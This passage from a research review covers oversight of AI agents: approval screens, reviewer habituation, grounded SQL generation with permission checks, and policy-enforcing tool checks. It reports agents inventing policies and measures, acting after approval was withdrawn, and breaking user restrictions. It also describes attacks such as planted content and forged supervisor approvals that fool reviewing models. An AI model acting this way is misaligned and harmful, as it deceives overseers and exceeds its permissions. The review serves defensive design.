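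Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. But the company's data from real use suggest a similar habit. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command, though they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. With a plan, the reviewer judges a whole piece of work, and plans probably come up much less often.

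Other evidence suggests that attention declines with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers left 28% fewer comments on agent-written code as they approved more of it, though it acknowledges that some of this decline may reflect justified trust. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

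Better information helps reviewers decide which requests to approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

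Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

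Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, first the exact details of the action and then the instruction and the log. Organising the same facts better may have helped further, but with 20 reviewers per screen the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they knew their job was to judge them.

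Software can make some of these decisions if it tracks which files an agent built from which data. When Hossain and colleagues let such a program block actions, one small model carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. It completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. This is still a permission check, but it depends on earlier steps as well as the current request.

### Would a reviewer notice a fabricated reason?

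None of these experiments tested whether people notice when an agent has invented its grounds for a request. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong summaries. The closest evidence is discouraging, because most annotators in Gurram's experiment accepted plausible results from tools that had never run, and people also miss faults in work that looks finished.

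In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have identified the failures. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it.

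*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested invented grounds more directly, on language models acting as reviewers, by adding different kinds of message to requests that the reviewer should have refused. Arguments, emotional appeals and pressure raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. A single unverified fact raised them by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models answered without reasoning first. One model, Seed, approved 42.1% of clearly forbidden requests that came with a forged approval from a supervisor, even with reasoning turned on. GPT-6.1 Sol approved none of the clearly forbidden requests. An invented goodwill period is also an unverified fact, so a reviewing model may need to see the actual policy, just as a person would.

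### The cost in time and autonomy

At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, approving 1,000 refunds would take about four and a half hours with the short description and just over nine hours with the best screen. The agent also has to wait for each decision. Anthropic reports that business customers using the automated classifier complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

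An agent can decide for itself when to consult the user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Those runs had a lower breach rate, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but this does not prove that asking prevented breaches. The simulated user also always replied and refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person might not do. And an agent that is confident about an invented policy may not ask.

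A fixed rule avoids relying on the agent's judgement. If the shop requires approval only for its 40 largest refunds, reviewing them with the best screen takes about 22 minutes, and staff have less reason to start approving them without checking. The other 960 refunds go through unreviewed, so the shop must rely on the spending cap and the order lookup to keep any losses from them small.

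## What happens when grounding and permissions are combined?

Most experiments test grounding or permissions, but not both. *GROUND*, a paper by Aravind Sasidharan Pillai, a data engineer at the vehicle-services company Cox Automotive, tests them together. Its system, also called GROUND, answers questions about a group of car dealerships by writing SQL queries. An answer is correct only if it follows the company's definitions and covers only the dealerships that the user is allowed to see.

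The system handles each question in five steps:

1. Software gathers the approved definitions of ten measures, such as service revenue. It adds the filters each measure needs, the permitted joins between tables and the user's row restriction.
2. The model reads this material with the question. It either writes a query or abstains and gives a reason, such as that nobody has defined the measure.
3. A program checks the text of the query before the database runs it. It looks for tables or columns that do not exist, unapproved formulas and joins, double counting, missing filters, a missing row restriction and searches with no date limit.
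4. If the query fails, the program lists the faults, and the model revises the query or abstains. It can revise up to three times.
5. The user gets the answer along with the query, definitions and filters behind it.

### A question from a regional manager

In one test question, the manager of the West region asks, "What was service revenue last month?" The approved definition counts only closed repair orders, retail customers, posted charges and active dealerships. When the model had only the table definitions, it wrote a query that looked like this in simplified form:

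```
SELECT SUM(labor + parts) FROM repair_lines
WHERE month = '2026-06'
```

With GROUND, the query also contained these conditions:

```
AND order_status = 'CLOSED'
AND customer_type = 'RETAIL'
AND line_status = 'POSTED'
AND dealer_status = 'ACTIVE'
AND region IN ('West')
```

The region condition comes from the manager's permissions and the other four come from the definition of revenue. With invented figures, the possible results are:

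| Conditions in the query | Result | Right for this manager? | Includes other regions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9.0 million | No | Yes |
| Definition only | $7.2 million | No | Yes |
| Region only | $2.0 million | No | No |
| Both | $1.6 million | Yes | No |

A check of the arithmetic alone might miss the problem with the $7.2 million, because it is the correct revenue for the whole company.

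### Exact definitions did not stop the leaks

Pillai's main test had 100 questions about synthetic data. The imaginary users were a national administrator, the West manager, someone from one dealer group and someone from a single dealership. The system was supposed to respond with a query to 82 of the questions and abstain on the other 18, for example when a question was about customer lifetime value, which the company had not defined.

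The evaluation compared GROUND with three simpler systems. One gave the model only the table definitions, a second gave it descriptions of tables and columns that matched words in the question, and a third gave it the approved business definitions. All four systems used Claude Opus 4.8 and told the model who was asking. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that providers usually charge for.

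| What the model had | Queries that ran | Right values | Missing filter | Broke row restriction | Correct abstentions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table definitions | 95 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 89 | 2,140 |
| Matching descriptions | 65 | 0 | 53 | 53 | 72 | 1,574 |
| Business definitions | 99 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 89 | 6,102 |
| GROUND | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 10,714 |

With the business definitions, the model no longer omitted filters, but it still broke the row restriction on 35% of questions. A definition of revenue specifies what to count, but not who may see the total. The Cube benchmark, which GROUND extends, did not test access restrictions.

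The 78% and 53% figures are less informative. The program also records a security violation when a query fails to exclude inactive dealerships, a rule that cannot be inferred from the table definitions alone. The percentages correspond to 78 and 53 questions, which match the numbers of queries that ran, so every query that ran appears to have failed the check. The system with matching descriptions probably broke the rule less often only because fewer of its queries ran.

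The row restriction also affects accuracy, because the correct total for the West manager covers only the West. With business definitions, 41 of the 82 answers had wrong values, and as many as 35 of those could be wrong because they violated the row restriction. Much of the rise in accuracy from 50% to 95% may therefore have come from applying the user's permissions.

GROUND missed four values. In one case the figures were right but in a different layout, and in the other three the question left out the year. GROUND used five times as many tokens as the system with only table definitions and took 7.8 seconds per question, compared with 6.1. Most of the extra tokens were the definitions and rules, which hardly change between questions, so a provider that stores and reuses them could reduce the cost.

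### A test with real complaints about cars

Software had generated most of the reference answers for the synthetic questions from the same definitions that GROUND used, which could have favoured GROUND. Pillai therefore repeated the test with 40 questions about 271,718 real complaints to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and wrote the reference queries by hand. In this test, an analyst at a car manufacturer could see only complaints about that manufacturer's vehicles. The complaints are public, so this restriction existed only for the experiment.

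| What the model had | Right values (%) | Broke row restriction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions | 65 | 33 |
| Matching descriptions | 62 | 25 |
| Business definitions | 68 | 33 |
| GROUND | 100 | 0 |

Here the business definitions did not reduce violations compared with bare tables. GROUND also handled restrictions that were easy to get wrong. For example, Ford Motor Company makes both Fords and Lincolns, so a filter for the make "Ford" would wrongly exclude the Lincolns. In three later runs with the same model, GROUND got 97% of the values right.

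The 100% is better evidence than the zero because it comes from a comparison with separately written queries. A total that included another manufacturer's complaints would usually not match. But the scoring accepted some answers with extra rows, so it would be less likely to catch a leak in a list.

### The rules held on every model, but judgement did not

Pillai then wrote 40 harder questions about the same complaints and tried them on four models. Sixteen asked for plausible-sounding but undefined measures, such as "injury rate" or "complaint severity index". Pillai deliberately left these terms off the list of measures to refuse, so the model had to detect that they were not among the approved ones. In other questions, Pillai used informal names such as "Chevy" or pressed for data outside the user's permissions.

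In the table, "without" means the average of the two systems that lacked business definitions, each run once. The GROUND figures are averages over three runs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right values: without | Right values: GROUND | Invented measures: without | Invented measures: GROUND | Broke row restriction: without | Broke row restriction: GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 86 | 55 | 7.5 | 11 | 0 |
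| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71 | 91 | 59 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 60 | 48 | 1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 25 | 70 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

No query broke the row restriction or left out a required filter in any run. Ordinary code enforces both rules by deciding whether a query may run. The model has to determine whether a measure is undefined or a question is too vague to answer, and it sometimes got this wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which Pillai treats as the strongest of the four models, invented a formula for year-on-year change in all three runs instead of refusing.

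That invention might do little harm, since year-on-year change is a familiar calculation. An invented "complaint severity index" would be worse, because a reader could not tell what the number meant.

The enforced rules also did not make weak models accurate. With GROUND, only 63% of Llama's queries for the harder questions ran, compared with an average of 95% without it. Pillai suggests that the long set of definitions and rules overburdened the model. GPT-5.2 was no more accurate on these questions with GROUND than without it, but all four models did better with GROUND on the ordinary complaint questions.

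A developer can turn some matters of judgement into enforced rules. GROUND lets the model write any SQL and then inspects the result, so the model can add its own growth formula. A compiled semantic layer, such as those dbt Labs and Ai tested, would return an error instead.

### Telling the model the rule and enforcing it

Only GROUND gave the model the user's access permissions. The model with business definitions was told that the West manager was asking but was not given the manager's row restriction, so its violations do not show that it would have ignored that restriction.

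Only nine of the 82 questions that needed a query led to a revision, so at most 11% of first drafts contained a violation that the program recognised. Some of those violations may have concerned a join or a filter. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from telling the model the rules, and the rest from the checks.

Pillai did not test either of the two systems an experiment would need to separate the two effects: one that only gives the model the restriction, and one that only checks the model's queries.

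The scorer uses code from the program that checks GROUND's queries. If that code fails to recognise a violation, the query runs and the scorer misses the violation too. A zero in the results therefore means that the shared code detected no violations in the queries that ran, and the lack of variation between runs follows from the design. Pillai confirmed that the scorer raised no false alarms on the reference queries, but this does not show how many violations it would miss. The paper acknowledges that the scorer might miss violations in unusual SQL.

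### Where to apply the row restriction

GROUND's checks search for patterns in a query's text, which is hard to do reliably because SQL allows many ways to write the same request. For example, a query might compute a total for the West in one part and a national total in another, and a program that looks only for the words "region IN ('West')" could pass it.

Agrawal and Indukuri describe a stronger arrangement. Their software shows the model only the parts of the data catalogue that the user may see. It then breaks the model's query into its grammatical parts and adds the row restriction wherever the query reads a protected table. It refuses any query that reads a table the user has no permission for. The restriction applies even if the model leaves it out, but the software still has to interpret every query correctly. Agrawal and Indukuri did not measure how often this prevents violations,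 and they warn that it does not replace a security audit.

Row-level security in the database does not depend on interpreting the model's text. If the database received the West manager's identity with the request, even the first query in the example would return only Western rows. It would still give $2.0 million instead of $1.6 million, because row-level security would not apply the rule that revenue excludes open orders. An organisation could combine database permissions with compiled definitions, so that neither protection depended on the model writing the right filter. Pillai did not test this combination.

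Row restrictions can also create a new kind of fabrication. If the West manager asks for the company's revenue and the assistant replies "The company's revenue was $1.6 million", the answer is false because that figure covers only the West. GROUND is designed to restrict such answers to the permitted dealerships and to state that restriction in the answer. Other systems need a similar label, especially when the database applies the restriction but the model's input doesn't mention it.

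The database can also enforce rules about changes. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra on tasks that required adding or changing records, with six rules the data had to satisfy. When the prompt did not mention the rules, every command the models wrote would have broken a rule without warning. The paper recommends putting such rules in the database, where they apply to every program that writes to it.

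### Agents that can change records

GROUND reads data but takes no actions, so it provides no direct evidence about refunds, deletions or payments. No published study appears to have given agents write access to business records, applied both grounding and permissions, and counted both unauthorised disclosures and wrong actions caused by fabrication. Several recent studies test parts of this design.

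The closest study is *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Before each tool call, software looks up the relevant records and checks the call against a written policy. The call goes ahead only if a rule permits it, all the requirements are met, nothing prohibits it and no necessary data is missing. An agent cannot meet a requirement by asserting that the customer has agreed, because the software does not accept the agent's text as evidence.

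The policy contains 45 rules for 43 tools. They cover matters such as whether the order belongs to the customer, whether a flight has already departed and whether the customer has confirmed the exact change. In effect, the rules extend the order lookup, which stopped some of the invented refunds, to many more conditions.

Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, each handled 278 tasks with and without the checks. Without the checks, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With them, no forbidden call ran. The software stopped 1,702 calls, but that number overstates the harm prevented because it covers twice as many conversations and includes malformed requests and repeated attempts.

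The checks did not greatly reduce the agents' usefulness. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checks and 70.9% when the software explained each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%. Even after an explained refusal, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9% of cases.

In another test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not change them. Direct attacks through malicious instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. But the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, because many of those tasks required changing a record. The completion rate stayed nearly the same for the telephone-company tasks, which rarely required such changes.

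The checks apply to an agent's tool calls but not to what it tells the customer. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of protected runs, compared with 41.0% of unprotected runs. Such a system could therefore stop an agent from paying an invalid refund but not from promising one, and the Air Canada case began with such a promise.

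The software is also only as reliable as the policy and the facts it receives. Sankar and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the software applies the written rules correctly. The proof does not cover mistakes in translating the company's policy into those rules or in recording whether a customer agreed. The researchers also did not count how many forbidden calls resulted from fabrication.

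### From an unsupported claim to an unsafe action

In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured how often unsupported claims lead to unsafe actions. Their agents read screens, web pages and documents and could click buttons or send emails. They counted the claims that had no trustworthy support and mattered to whether an action was allowed, such as a claim about a recipient's identity, and calculated the share that led to an unsafe action. This share resembles the second factor in the accounting for wrong actions, the chance that someone or something acts on a fabrication.

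In an audit of 500 tasks, the share was 100% for agents with no defence and 49.6% for agents with safety instructions. It was zero when software required separate evidence for each important claim. In this design, the model may propose an action, but other programs must confirm the facts by examining the screen or document.

The chance that an unsupported claim gets an action approved depends on three kinds of failure. If *p* is the unsupported fact, then

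$$P(\text{wrong approval}) \le \delta_{\text{list}} + \delta_{\text{bypass}} + \varepsilon_p$$

where the terms are the chance that the list of required facts is incomplete, the chance that the action bypasses the check and the chance that the checking program wrongly accepts *p*. With invented values of 0.5%, 0.1% and 1%, the limit is 1.6%. An action that rests on several unsupported facts needs an ε term for each.

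These percentages do not describe ordinary work, because in many of the tasks an attacker had planted misleading content and the evidence came from screens and documents instead of business tables. The 0% result is also partly due to the system's design, which refuses any action without the required evidence. In a separate test of 200 complete tasks, the system took no unsafe actions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7%.

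*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used an ontology to describe what an agent must know before acting. For example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an attacker's email gives a false address for her and calls it verified. The ontology requires a verified recipient, so the software pauses the action while the agent looks Dora up in the contacts. The two addresses conflict, so the software blocks the message. The software would run the same check on a recipient that the agent had made up.

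In Xiong and colleagues' tests on three benchmarks, no attack succeeded. However, the ontology explains little of that result. When they removed its checks on facts in one benchmark, attacks succeeded only 0.21% of the time, because other protections remained. Removing the checks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed under attack by 10.7 percentage points. The study did not measure how often agents acted on information they had made up.

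### Acting only when the missing facts do not matter

A system that demands complete evidence will refuse many actions that would have been safe. Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, propose acting when every possible value of the missing facts would lead to the same decision. If *C* is the set of ways to fill the gaps and π is the organisation's policy, the software takes action *a* only when

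$$\{\pi(c) : c \in C\} = \{a\}$$

In a test by Shan and colleagues, three models read a security advisory and recorded facts about a software flaw. In one case, two models recorded that attackers were known to be exploiting the flaw, while the third found no answer. A majority vote would have recorded the exploitation as confirmed and led to an immediate repair. Their software recorded a conflict instead. It abstained because the policy required immediate repair, urgent repair or monitoring, depending on the missing fact.

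Across 36 recorded cases, the method never acted in the 12 where it should have abstained, while majority voting acted in one of them. But the method decided only 17 of the 24 cases that had a clear answer, compared with 20 for voting. These differences are too small to show which method is better. Separate permissions controlled which program could change each part of the shared record, and they blocked all 72 attempts by the wrong program.

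The method cannot detect a fabrication that all three models agree on. It also needs a policy that covers every combination of facts, which is practical for five fields with a few possible values each but much harder for an open-ended request.

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) uses a simpler method. Its software blocks any action that a rule prohibits, allows one only if a rule covers it and all the required evidence is present, and sends everything else to a human reviewer. This avoids guessing, but missing evidence adds to the reviewers' workload.

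### Facts and approvals that change before the action

A check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. An agent might read a manager's approval for a software release, spend an hour preparing the release and publish it after the manager has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models in such situations. Without a notice of the change, all five went ahead in most cases, even when they could have discovered the change by checking again. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two.

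The remedy is to recheck the approval and the facts behind it in the same operation that makes the change. In a set of programming tasks, agents tried 12 times to publish code to a live system after someone had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only the code allowed every attempt, while one that also checked the approval allowed none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents then published to a test system for which they had separate permission.

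Checking approvals and facts separately may not be enough. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of a document, later approves version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. An agent could present the approval for version 7, which is still valid, together with proof that version 8 is current. Both would pass separate checks, even though nobody currently approves version 8. The software therefore also has to confirm that the approval and the facts refer to the same version.

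*VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to queries on an ontology. Suppose a company approves a purchase order because the supplier holds a safety certificate, then starts keeping certificates in a new table. The old query may still return the same order, but from outdated evidence. Zhang's software records which data justified each approval. In 40 test scenarios where the query returned the same objects before and after a change, the software kept 22 approvals and blocked 18.

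*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) adds a check on the result. Its software pauses a database change before it becomes final and compares all its effects with what someone approved. This could catch an approved invoice update that also triggers an unexpected notification. Like Pysklo and colleagues' test, the check examines the records instead of the agent's report, but it runs while the database can still undo the change.

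### When checking a fact requires access to it

An agent that must gather evidence before acting needs permission to read that evidence. *DEPUTYBENCH* distinguishes rules that restrict an action, such as a payment, from rules that restrict reading. The agent can look through the records without breaking a rule if only the payment is restricted, but if some records are restricted too, opening one it isn't permitted to read is itself a violation.

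Suppose a travel company refunds customers who cancel because of illness. An agent that accepts every claim of illness may refund a false one, but if it checks the customer's medical file, it may see far more than the decision requires. Limiting the agent to the fields it needs would help. The company could also have a separate program read the file and return only "eligible" or "not eligible", so that the agent doesn't see the diagnosis.
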